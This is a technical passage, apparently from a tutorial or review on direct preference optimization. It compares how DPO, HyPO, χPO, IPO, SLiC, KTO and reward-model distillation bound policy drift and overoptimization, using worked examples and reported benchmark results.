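which is smallest at $m=0$, where it equals $2\log 2\approx 1.39$. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ 49.5 percent each and $y_3$ 1 percent. Before training, $m$ is already zero. It is also zero for a policy that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ 1 percent each and $y_3$ 98 percent, so the loss is 1.39 for both policies at every β. In RLHF, the second policy would incur a penalty for about 4.4 nats of KL divergence, because nearly every response sampled from it would be $y_3$.

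In the general argument, the change in log probabilities, $\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a vector $v$ with an entry for every possible response to every prompt. Each labeled pair is a row of a matrix $Q$, with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The product $Qv$ lists all the margins, and the loss depends only on these. Adding any vector $u$ from the null space of $Q$, where $Qu=0$, to $v$ leaves every margin unchanged. This null space is very large for any real preference dataset.

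In the example, the rows of $Q$ are $(1,-1,0)$ and $(-1,1,0)$, and its null space contains $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Subtracting 3.9 from the log probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ and adding 4.6 to that of $y_3$ turns the first policy into the second. The probabilities must still add up to one, but the probability that labeled responses lose can go to an unlabeled one.

The contradictory labels give the example a finite minimum, but the same freedom exists without them. A policy that gives the preferred response 40 percent probability and the rejected one 10 percent has the same margin as a policy that gives them 4 and 1 percent. To test whether probability shifts this way in training, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of three choices, with three demonstrations and one labeled pair. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the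 data at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, although DPO's results varied considerably between runs.

A real language model can't adjust each response independently, because all its responses depend on the same weights. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can be an advantage. Suppose three equally likely responses have the features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the policy scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. If a labeler prefers the second response to the first, training shifts weight to the second feature, which raises the third response's score even more. The probabilities might become 9, 24 and 67 percent, so the preferred response is less likely than before and most of the probability is on a response that nobody labeled. The policy has generalized well if the third response is the best one and overoptimized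 if it is bad, but the labels don't show which is the case.

### Adding a KL term on fresh samples

Song and colleagues use coverage conditions to compare what DPO and RLHF require of their data. Global coverage means that no policy training could produce makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does. DPO's shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the implicit reward's average squared error on the reference policy's responses. For language models, $C$ can be so large that the bound is of little use. If the reference policy produces a response once in a billion samples and training could make that response certain, $C$ would be at least a billion.

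RLHF's penalty keeps the policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy as long as the reward model's scores are bounded, so RLHF needs coverage only for policies within that divergence. If scores lie between −5 and 5 and β is 0.1, the theory guarantees a KL divergence of at most 100 nats. This limit is loose, but DPO has no such limit. Song and colleagues prove that, without global coverage, DPO can return a policy with infinite KL divergence even if its implicit reward is nearly correct on the reference policy's responses. Their proof uses a response that the reference policy never produces. Language models normally give every response some probability, so in practice the divergence would be very large rather than infinite.

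Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds the missing term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{HyPO}}=L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

During training, the policy generates new responses, and the algorithm compares their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. These responses need no labels or reward model. In the three-response example, 98 percent of the samples would be $y_3$, each with a log ratio of about 4.6, so the new term would push down the probability of $y_3$.

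On TL;DR, HyPO raised the win rate of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and reduced its KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2 to 46.4 percent and the KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats. Song and colleagues also trained the last four layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model on general conversations. DPO lowered its score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

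DPO and HyPO ended at different KL divergences in the TL;DR runs, so the results don't show whether DPO with a higher β or fewer steps would have done as well as HyPO. HyPO also loses part of DPO's main advantage, because generating responses during training takes a lot of compute. It still doesn't need PPO's reward model or critic, but its win rates on TL;DR were lower than those reported for PPO.

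### Replacing the logarithm

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty even when developers apply it correctly. Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), changes the function that DPO applies to the probability ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\text{DPO: }\;\log z\qquad\qquad \chi\text{PO: }\;\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

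χPO also clips the scaled difference between the two responses, but leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. The added $z$ comes from the χ² divergence, which depends on the average probability ratio rather than the average of its logarithm. If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, $\log z$ rises by 6.9, while $z$ rises by 999.

As a result, χPO can fit a preference label with a much smaller change in probability than DPO. Suppose β is 0.1, fitting the label requires a reward difference of 2, and the rejected response keeps its original probability. DPO reaches that difference when the preferred response is about 485 million times as likely as before, while χPO reaches it at about 18 times. More generally, if true rewards range from 0 to $R$, the ideal χPO policy makes no response more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely, up to a constant factor, while the corresponding limit for DPO is $\exp(R/\beta)$.

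χPO also has a weaker coverage requirement. Huang and colleagues measure how well the data cover a policy by the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over that policy's own responses. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability one half has a coefficient of 2, and one that always gives a response with reference probability 5 percent has a coefficient of 20. To match a given policy, χPO needs a number of labeled pairs that grows with that policy's coefficient. DPO's requirement grows with the largest coefficient among all the policies it could produce, even if the policy worth matching is well covered.

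In a small example from the same paper, the reference policy gives an ordinary response worth 0.5 half the time. It gives each of two rare responses 5 percent of the time, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Its remaining responses are worth 0. The labeled pairs happen to include neither rare response, and the fitted reward swaps their values. With β = 0.1, DPO's ideal policy for this reward gives the worthless rare response 94 percent of the time, and true reward falls from the reference policy's 0.30 to 0.03. χPO's ideal policy gives it 26 percent of the time, and true reward rises to 0.36. A higher β helps DPO, but its true reward doesn't exceed about 0.34 at any β.

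These guarantees depend on assumptions that the training loss doesn't enforce. In the three-response example, the χPO loss is also unchanged when probability moves to $y_3$, because $y_1$ and $y_2$ still have equal ratios. The theory excludes that policy by assuming that implicit rewards stay within a bound for every response, including unlabeled ones, but clipping during training affects only the labeled pairs. The theory also relies on the Bradley–Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer the same kind of guarantee when preferences may be circular.

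The experiments compared χPO with DPO using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives average win rates for the final checkpoints of three runs.

| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

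With β = 0.05 and one epoch, a common setting for DPO, the two methods did about equally well. χPO did better than DPO when β was too low or training went on too long. Poor choices of β or training length therefore do much less harm with χPO, but it doesn't clearly raise the best achievable quality. Its performance still declined after four epochs at β = 0.05. Part of its advantage at equal β comes simply from a stronger penalty.

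### Supervised losses and importance weights

Adding a supervised loss is simpler. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) starts from an objective that maximizes the policy's reward under an adversarial reward model, which is chosen to minimize that reward relative to a baseline while still fitting the labels. The resulting method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), trains on the DPO loss plus the ordinary fine-tuning loss $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ on responses from the baseline. If the baseline is the reference policy in the three-response example, this added loss averages about 0.7 on $y_1$ and $y_2$ before training and 4.6 after the shift to $y_3$, so RPO would favor the policy before the shift.

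The extra loss protects responses in the data without limiting what else the policy produces. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined loss can't match χPO's coverage guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't meet this condition. The extra loss could still help in practice, but experimental support for it is also weak. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, RPO still overoptimized at β = 0.01.

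Nguyen and colleagues instead weight each pair's loss by how likely the current policy is to produce both responses, relative to the reference policy:

$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\;\epsilon\right)$$

This is importance weighting, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. The cap $\epsilon$ prevents a few pairs from dominating an update. (The printed formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, which would make $\epsilon$ a floor, but the accompanying text describes a cap.)

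If the policy in the three-response example moved to $y_3$, the weight on the labeled pairs would fall to about 0.0004. Training would nearly stop, but nothing would move the policy back. The method therefore works like automatic early stopping, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Its theory also assumes that the pairs came from the reference policy, so the weights are wrong for preference data collected from other models.

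Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TL;DR for two epochs. A gold reward model provided both the labels and the evaluation. At β = 0.01, only importance weighting and χPO avoided overoptimization. The other methods' performance peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data. Importance weighting settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the methods on conversation data, using β = 0.05 and one epoch.

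| Method | Anthropic data, win rate by reward model | Anthropic data, win rate by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.77% | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.85% | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| RPO | 81.50% | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 81.25% | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Importance weighting | 84.60% | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

RPO did worse than plain DPO on every measure, though sometimes only slightly. Importance weighting beat DPO on all four, but its margins on the last two benchmarks were small, and χPO's results were mixed. On the Anthropic data, the reward model ranked the policy trained with a length penalty second, while GPT-4 ranked it last, 13 points below DPO. A developer who had tuned the length penalty using only the reward model would have thought it an improvement.

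### Choosing β and a stopping point

A β of 0.05 with one epoch is a reasonable first run, since Huang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both treat it as standard for DPO. Developers should then try β values several times higher and lower, and save checkpoints about every tenth of an epoch. Evaluating only the final checkpoint could miss the best policy, because quality peaked after roughly 25 percent of an epoch in Rafailov and colleagues' runs with the weakest KL constraint and after about half an epoch in some of Huang and colleagues' DPO runs.

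Each checkpoint needs two measurements, the KL divergence on responses sampled from the current policy and an estimate of true reward from a judge that had no part in the labeling. Between these evaluations, developers can use the average log ratio on held-out preferred responses to track how far the policy has moved from the reference model. This takes little compute because it requires no generation. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose and then fell with this quantity too, but locating the peak still requires some measurements of true reward.

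If quality peaks early in the epoch, β is probably too low. If it is still rising at the end, the developer can lower β or train for longer. When several checkpoints are about equally good, the one with the smallest KL divergence is the safer choice. Small differences in win rate shouldn't decide the choice of checkpoint, because a win rate near 50 percent on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points. The best of 20 checkpoints will also look better than it is, so the chosen checkpoint needs another evaluation on new prompts.

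Training a separate policy for every β may cost too much. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work that approximated the policy for a nearby value by combining a trained policy with the reference policy. The RLHF solution shows why this should work. If $\pi_\beta$ is optimal for β, the optimal policy for another value β′ is

$$\pi_{\beta'}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\beta'}$$

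Doubling β takes the square root of each probability ratio. This is exact only for optimal policies and whole responses, so it is better for choosing which β to try next than for replacing the training run.

More data may justify a lower β. Under the theory for χPO, developers who know nothing about coverage should set β proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labeled pairs, so quadrupling the pairs would halve β. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best value from the data alone. DPO has no guarantee comparable to χPO's.

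Larger models may also tolerate a lower β, since the declines were gentler at 6.9 billion parameters, but this is an extrapolation. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger models. The largest model in any of these experiments was the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and Song and colleagues trained only four of its layers. Moving from a small model to a large one therefore requires a new sweep of β.

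If the best DPO checkpoint comes too early to be useful, the online KL term is the most direct fix, because only it measures the unlabeled responses that the policy now produces. χPO is a sensible alternative when generating responses during training takes too much compute. Each needs its own sweep, since the same β can lead to very different KL divergences under different losses.

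## Bounded targets in preference losses

Under DPO, the optimal margin between preferred and rejected responses can be infinite. Bounded preference losses give the margin a finite target. Because direct preference training has no separate reward score to cap, these losses are the closest equivalent to reward capping, but they limit the margin only for responses in the labeled pairs.

### Why DPO's best margin can be infinite

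Suppose many people compare a concise summary with a padded one, and a fraction $p$ of them prefer the concise one. The DPO loss is smallest when the implicit rewards predict that fraction exactly, so that $\sigma(\beta m)=p$ and

$$m=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β = 0.1 and 80 percent agreement, the margin that minimizes the loss is $\ln 4/0.1\approx 13.9$ nats, which multiplies the concise summary's odds by about a million. The margin rises to about 46 nats at 99 percent agreement and is infinite at 100 percent. Raising β to 1 divides the first two margins by ten but leaves the third infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, conclude that KL regularization weakens as preferences get closer to unanimous.

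They add that small samples make preferences look more unanimous than they are. If 80 percent of people prefer the concise summary, three labelers will all choose it about half the time. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every preference looks unanimous, and in this example one label in five would favor the padded summary.

A reward model in RLHF has the same problem, because developers fit it with the same kind of loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it does less harm there because developers regularize the reward model, which then underfits the labels and gives finite scores. If the reward model stops at a lead of 2 points, the best policy at β = 0.1 has a margin of 20 nats. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection. (Some methods restore it by training the policy to match a reward model's scores.)

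In practice, DPO runs stop long before the margin becomes infinite. The lack of a limit on the margin matters most when training makes many passes through the data or when β is low, because a low β makes the gradient on each pair shrink more slowly as the margin grows.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) applies the argument to facts that the reference policy hasn't learned. If the reference policy assigns similarly low probabilities to the right and wrong answers, DPO can still lower its loss by widening the margin between them, and the paper argues that this makes the policy more confident without teaching it the fact. It proposes bounding the margin. But the theorem relies on the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin, which is negative for familiar facts too. A negative slope doesn't show that confidence in false answers must rise, because the margin between two labeled answers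 can grow while a third answer remains the most likely.

### IPO's finite target

IPO, short for identity preference optimization, comes from a more general objective that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use to compare preference methods:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p^*(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the pairs, and τ corresponds to β. The function $\Psi$ determines how much a higher probability of winning is worth. Under the Bradley–Terry model, using the log odds, $\Psi(q)=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. Raising a response's probability of winning from 99 to 99.9 percent then increases $\Psi$ by 2.3, while raising it from 50 to 80 percent increases $\Psi$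 by only 1.4. IPO uses the probability itself, $\Psi(q)=q$, so the same changes increase $\Psi$ by 0.009 and 0.3.

With this choice, developers can train on labeled pairs by minimizing a squared error:

$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(m-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

If τ is 0.1, the target is 5 nats, which multiplies the preferred response's odds by 148. The factor of one half is easiest to see with two equally common responses, one of which always beats the other. Half of the winning response's opponents are copies of itself, which it beats half the time, so it wins three quarters of its comparisons. The other response wins one quarter. The difference is one half, and dividing it by τ gives the target.

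If the reference policy also gives these two responses equal probability, IPO's best policy gives the winner 62 percent at τ = 1 and 99.3 percent at τ = 0.1. DPO's best policy gives it 100 percent at either value. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies over three responses, with one label per pair and a consistent ranking across pairs. DPO moved all the probability to the top response at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was high. For a uniform reference policy at τ = 1, the exact IPO solution gives the three responses probabilities of 45, 32 and 23 percent.

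The three targets in that experiment can't all be met. If the first response leads the second by 0.5 nats and the second leads the third by 0.5, the first must lead the third by 1, not 0.5. IPO instead produces leads of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67. This matters when developers build several pairs from one ranked list of responses, because giving every pair the same target conflicts with the ranking.

Another of the paper's tests is hard to interpret. The paper reports that DPO eliminates a response that never wins, regardless of τ, but the printed dataset contains only two contradictory labels on one pair. With those labels, neither loss would move a policy away from uniform. None of the experiments used a language model, which the paper leaves to later work.

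### Converting between versions of IPO

The same β can give different targets, depending on how an implementation writes the loss. Rafailov and colleagues use $(\beta m-1)^2$, whose target is $1/\beta$, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, uses $(\beta m-\tfrac12)^2$, whose target is 5 nats at the same β. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* keeps the original form with β in place of τ, which also gives 5 nats. A developer using the original form would need to halve β to match Rafailov and colleagues' target.

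The size of the margin can decide which response ends up more likely. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one. A margin of 5 nats leaves the rejected response almost seven times as likely, while a margin of 10 nats makes the preferred response 22 times as likely.

Loss scaling and token averaging also affect the conversion. The form $(\beta m-1)^2$ equals $\beta^2(m-1/\beta)^2$, so at β = 0.1 its gradients are 100 times smaller than those of an unscaled loss with the same target, which can change the effect of gradient clipping and the learning rate. Some software averages the log ratios over tokens instead of summing them. A target of 5 nats per token would then amount to 250 nats between two 50-token responses, so the bound would hardly restrict training.

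### Mixed and mistaken labels

When labelers disagree, IPO lowers its target in proportion to the majority's lead. If a fraction $p$ of labels favor one response and the loss is $(\beta m-1)^2$, the average loss is

$$p\,(\beta m-1)^2+(1-p)\,(\beta m+1)^2$$

which is smallest at $\beta m=2p-1$. Agreement of 80 percent reduces the target from 10 to 6 nats, and an even split reduces it to zero. Discarding minority votes before training would throw away this effect. With one label per pair, it depends on the policy treating similar pairs alike, so that their conflicting labels average out.

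*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says IPO is more robust to noisy labels because a mislabeled pair has bounded influence. However, only the pair's target margin is bounded. Its effect on a single update grows without limit as the policy moves toward the correct answer. At β = 0.1, the IPO loss $(\beta m-1)^2$ has a slope of size 0.2 for a pair with a margin of zero, and 0.4 for a mislabeled pair when the policy has already learned a margin of 10 nats in the correct direction. The corresponding DPO slopes are 0.05 and 0.073, and the DPO slope can never exceed 0.1. IPO may still handle noise better over a long run, because DPO keeps increasing the margin on a mislabeled pair until the policy has memorized it.

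### Hinge losses, smoothed labels and KTO

SLiC's hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-\beta m)$, stops favoring a larger margin $m$ at the same point as Rafailov and colleagues' version of IPO. The loss is flat beyond that point, so it doesn't pull the policy back from larger margins as IPO does. With mixed labels, the margin that minimizes the average loss is 10 nats (at $\beta=0.1$), whether the majority is 51 or 99 percent. *RePO* (2025) builds a preference loss on the ReLU function, which has the same flat section.

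*SLiC-HF* (2023), the original version of SLiC for human preferences, requires the preferred response's log probability to exceed the rejected one's by a set margin, without using a reference policy in that comparison. It adds a supervised loss to keep the policy close to the fine-tuned model. The margin is therefore a target for the final odds between the two responses, whereas the version that Rafailov and colleagues tested sets a target for the change in those odds. If the fine-tuned model already favors the preferred response by the required margin, the original hinge loss is zero for that pair.

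Label smoothing keeps DPO's logistic loss but treats each label as wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Conservative DPO uses

$$L_{\text{cons}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

For a unanimous pair, the best margin is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $\ln 9/0.1\approx 22$ nats. Reducing it to 10 nats would take $\varepsilon\approx 0.27$, so modest smoothing bounds the margin more loosely than IPO does.

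Robust DPO starts from the same assumption about errors but has the opposite effect:

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss corrects for random label flips, so its average over noisy labels equals the DPO loss on clean ones. If 80 percent of noisy labels favor a response and 10 percent of labels are flipped, then 87.5 percent of clean labels favor it, which calls for a larger margin than DPO would use. For a unanimous pair, the loss has no lower limit, and the gradient toward a larger margin never shrinks to zero. The conservative version is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants a bound, even though both losses have a parameter for label noise.

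The table gives the best margins in nats at β = 0.1, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ for the two versions that use it.

| Loss | 100% agreement | 80% agreement | 60% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | 13.9 | 4.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 22.0 | 10.5 | 3.2 |
| Robust DPO | infinite | 19.5 | 5.1 |
| IPO, $(\beta m-1)^2$ | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| IPO, $(m-1/(2\beta))^2$ | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| SLiC, $\max(0,1-\beta m)$ | 10 or more | 10 | 10 |

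*KTO* (2024) introduced a loss for individual responses that people mark as good or bad, so it has no pairwise margin. It passes each response's log ratio, measured from a reference point, through a sigmoid, so responses far above or below that point have little effect on training. If β times the distance is 4, the slope is only 7 percent of its maximum. By contrast, DPO gives almost the full gradient weight to a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong.

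KTO's loss levels off, which could explain why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends it for noisy feedback. A false label has little effect on a response that the policy already rates correctly, though a correct label has equally little effect when the policy is badly wrong. Levelling off limits how much each response contributes to the loss, but it doesn't set a finite target that would limit how far the policy can move. If 80 percent of people mark a response as good, the loss with a fixed reference point still falls as the response becomes more likely, however likely it already is.

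### Margins that don't set a limit

Several methods have a "target margin" that makes the policy separate responses further. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes the losses of two of them, SimPO and ODPO, in a common form:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\,[\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-\gamma_0)]$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\gamma_0$ is the target margin between them. When the two scores are equal, a $\gamma_0$ of 1 makes the push to separate them 46 percent stronger than with no target. For a unanimous pair, training keeps pushing the scores apart after their difference reaches $\gamma_0$, so the target doesn't cap the difference. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also adds a margin to DPO, which is larger when the reference policy gives both responses low probability.

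A bounded gradient doesn't guarantee a bounded margin either. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) weights each pair's DPO loss using a separate reward model and proves that the gradient is bounded. But as long as a pair's weight is positive, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Plain DPO also has a bounded gradient, since the slope of its loss with respect to the margin never exceeds β in magnitude.

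### Bounding each response

Even with a limit on the margin, both responses in a pair can become less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism of IPO, which controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but doesn't keep either one near its original value.

*Cal-DPO* (2024) addresses this by adding a calibration loss for the implicit rewards, and it shows that developers can combine the same loss with IPO or SLiC. If the log ratios were at targets of +5 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one, subtracting 3 from both would leave the margin at 10 but would now raise the loss. This makes it harder for the labeled responses to lose probability together, but the loss still doesn't measure how the policy distributes the remaining probability among unlabeled responses.

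Bounded-DPO, from *Rethinking DPO* (2025), limits how much the policy can gain by making the rejected response less likely. It replaces that response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities. With equal weights, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero adds at most 0.69 nats to the margin, so any further improvement must come from making the preferred response more likely.

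*Rethinking DPO* tested this on a toy task with four prompts and four responses to each. DPO failed to suppress some responses outside the data, as did DPOP, which penalizes a fall in the preferred response's probability. Bounded-DPO and DPO with an added supervised loss did better. However, Bounded-DPO's loss is lowest when the preferred response has a probability close to 1, so it keeps probability on labeled responses by encouraging the policy to memorize them, even when the label is wrong.

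*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) adds a regularizer that makes the loss go to infinity as any response's probability approaches zero. The optimum therefore gives every response a nonzero probability. This guarantees that a finite solution exists, but a developer still has to check whether it is close enough to the reference policy.

Huang and colleagues clip the scaled difference between the two responses in χPO at twice the range of the true reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a pair stops affecting training once its scaled difference reaches 2 or falls below −2. The pairs below −2 are the ones the policy ranks most confidently in the wrong order. The experiments compared χPO only with DPO, not with IPO or DPO with only clipping added, so they don't show how much the clipping contributes.

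### How well the comparison with reward capping holds

In theory, IPO caps the reward, because its objective is the RLHF objective with the probability of winning as the reward, which can't exceed 1. The sigmoid cap that Fu and colleagues recommend for RLHF is nearly the same, since it is the Bradley–Terry probability of beating a reference response. With a reward between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, the optimal policy can't change the odds between any two responses by more than a factor of about 22,000, even if neither response has a label.

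But this guarantee holds only if the pairs cover every response that the reference policy can produce. An appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describes three equally likely responses, of which the data compare only the first two. Suppose the first always wins and τ is 1. IPO then requires only that the first be 1.65 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 62, 38 and 0 percent meet this target, but so do 6.2, 3.8 and 90 percent. Like DPO's loss, IPO's squared loss depends here only on the ratio between the two compared responses' probabilities, so changing the shape of the loss can't control the third response. A reward cap in RLHF works differently because a policy that favored the third response would sample it often, and each sample would get a bounded score and count toward the KL penalty.

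A finite target can still help when unlabeled responses gain probability through generalization. In Song and colleagues' example with response features, the third response's log-probability lead over the first is always twice the second's. Under DPO, both leads keep growing until the unlabeled third response has nearly all the probability. With a target of 1 nat for the second response's lead, training stops with the three responses at 9, 24 and 67 percent. With a target of 5 nats, the third response ends up with 99.3 percent, so the target needs to be fairly small to make much difference.

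A reward cap can't correct the order of two responses that the reward model ranks wrongly, and a bounded target similarly still moves the policy in the wrong direction when the label is wrong. IPO has the additional problem that, when the labels agree, its target change is the same whether the rejected response is slightly wordy or dangerously wrong. If the reference policy strongly favors the dangerous response, that response can remain more likely than the preferred one even after training reaches the target.

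### What the experiments show

Rafailov and colleagues' summarization study gives the most direct comparison on language models. At the same β, IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence than DPO and SLiC and was less prone to overoptimization, especially in the largest model.

SLiC's results make it harder to credit the bound for IPO's difference from DPO. SLiC stops increasing each pair's margin at the same point as IPO, yet it performed much like DPO. One possible reason is that only IPO reduces margins that have grown too large. Updates on some pairs also change the margins of others, and SLiC's hinge loss does not correct a margin that ends up above the target. If so, reducing excessive margins matters more than where the loss stops increasing them.

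IPO's lower KL divergence could also account for part of its advantage. A policy that moves less from the reference model has less opportunity to overoptimize, and a developer could get the same effect with DPO by raising β or stopping sooner. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, IPO and SLiC as part of one family of convex losses, and found that different losses in the family achieved similar trade-offs between regularization and performance, though their best hyperparameters differed. This suggests a well-tuned DPO run may do as well as a well-tuned IPO run, although IPO could still be easier to tune.

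A bounded target also doesn't remove the need to measure KL on newly generated responses. In Rafailov and colleagues' toy task, IPO moved probability to unlabeled sequences, as did DPO and SLiC.

### Choosing a target

Implementations define β differently, so developers should choose the target margin in nats and then calculate the coefficient. A sensible starting point is the best DPO checkpoint's average margin on held-out pairs, and developers should also try a few values above and below it. They should then compare IPO and DPO at similar KL divergences, because comparing them at equal β mostly shows which loss has the stronger constraint.

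Before training, developers can also calculate the reference policy's log odds of the rejected response over the preferred one in each pair. If these log odds exceed the target, the rejected response will still be more likely when IPO reaches zero loss on that pair. A few such pairs may be acceptable if the preferences are about style. If any of the rejected responses are unsafe, developers need a higher target for those pairs or a different way to train on them.

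## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties in direct preference training

In RLHF, an uncertainty penalty lowers the score of a response the policy has generated. Offline direct preference training has no such score, because no reward model rates the policy's responses. A developer who wants to use an ensemble must apply it elsewhere, such as in setting the target for each pair, selecting pairs or generating responses.

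It matters where a method measures uncertainty, because there are two kinds. Reward models may differ in which of two labeled responses they score higher, or in how highly they score a response outside the data. DPO's overoptimization comes largely from responses outside the data, but most proposed methods measure only the uncertainty about labeled responses.

### Distilling reward models into the policy

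Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring the reward model back without reinforcement learning. They fit a reward model $r$ to the preference data and then train the policy to reproduce its score differences:

$$L_{\text{distill}}(r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta m\big)^2\big]$$

Here $m$ is the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$. The loss is zero when the margin equals the reward gap divided by β, so a finite gap gives a finite margin even if every label agrees. IPO is the special case in which the gap is always 1. Developers can compute all the scores before training, and the reward model can be larger than the policy.

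With several reward models, a simple cautious rule is to use the smallest reward gap between the two responses. Suppose one model scores a concise summary 3.5 points above a padded one and another scores it 0.5 above. At β = 0.1, the mean gap of 2.0 sets a target margin of 20 nats, while the smallest gap of 0.5 sets a margin of 5. If the second model scored the padded summary higher, a cautious target margin would be zero.

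Fisch and colleagues use a less direct rule. They look for the policy whose average improvement over the reference policy is largest under the least favorable reward model, and they approximate it with this loss:

$$L=\min_i L_{\text{distill}}(r_i)+\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term trains the policy toward whichever reward model it already fits best. In the example, a policy with a margin of zero has losses of 12.25 and 0.25 under the two models, so training moves its margin toward the second model's 5 nats. The KL term favors reward models that require less change. It reverses the direction of RLHF's KL divergence and averages over the reference policy's responses, so it does little to discourage responses that the reference policy rarely gives. If the policy moved 10 percent of its probability to a response that the reference policy gives once in a billion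 samples, this term would be about 0.1 nats, compared with 1.7 for the usual divergence.

Distillation matches the RLHF solution only if the training pairs cover all possible responses. But because those pairs need no human labels, developers can add responses that the policy has started to produce, provided the reward models score them sensibly.

The main experiment tested the methods on biased preference data. An "oracle" reward model relabeled TL;DR summary pairs and later scored the policies, so it served as a separate measure of true reward, like a gold model. Fisch and colleagues selected sets of 30,000 pairs, and the share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20 to 80 percent across sets. They started the policies and reward models from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and trained the ensemble's five members on subsets with different length biases. When the longer summary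 won at most half the time, the distilled policies beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When it won more than 60 percent of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

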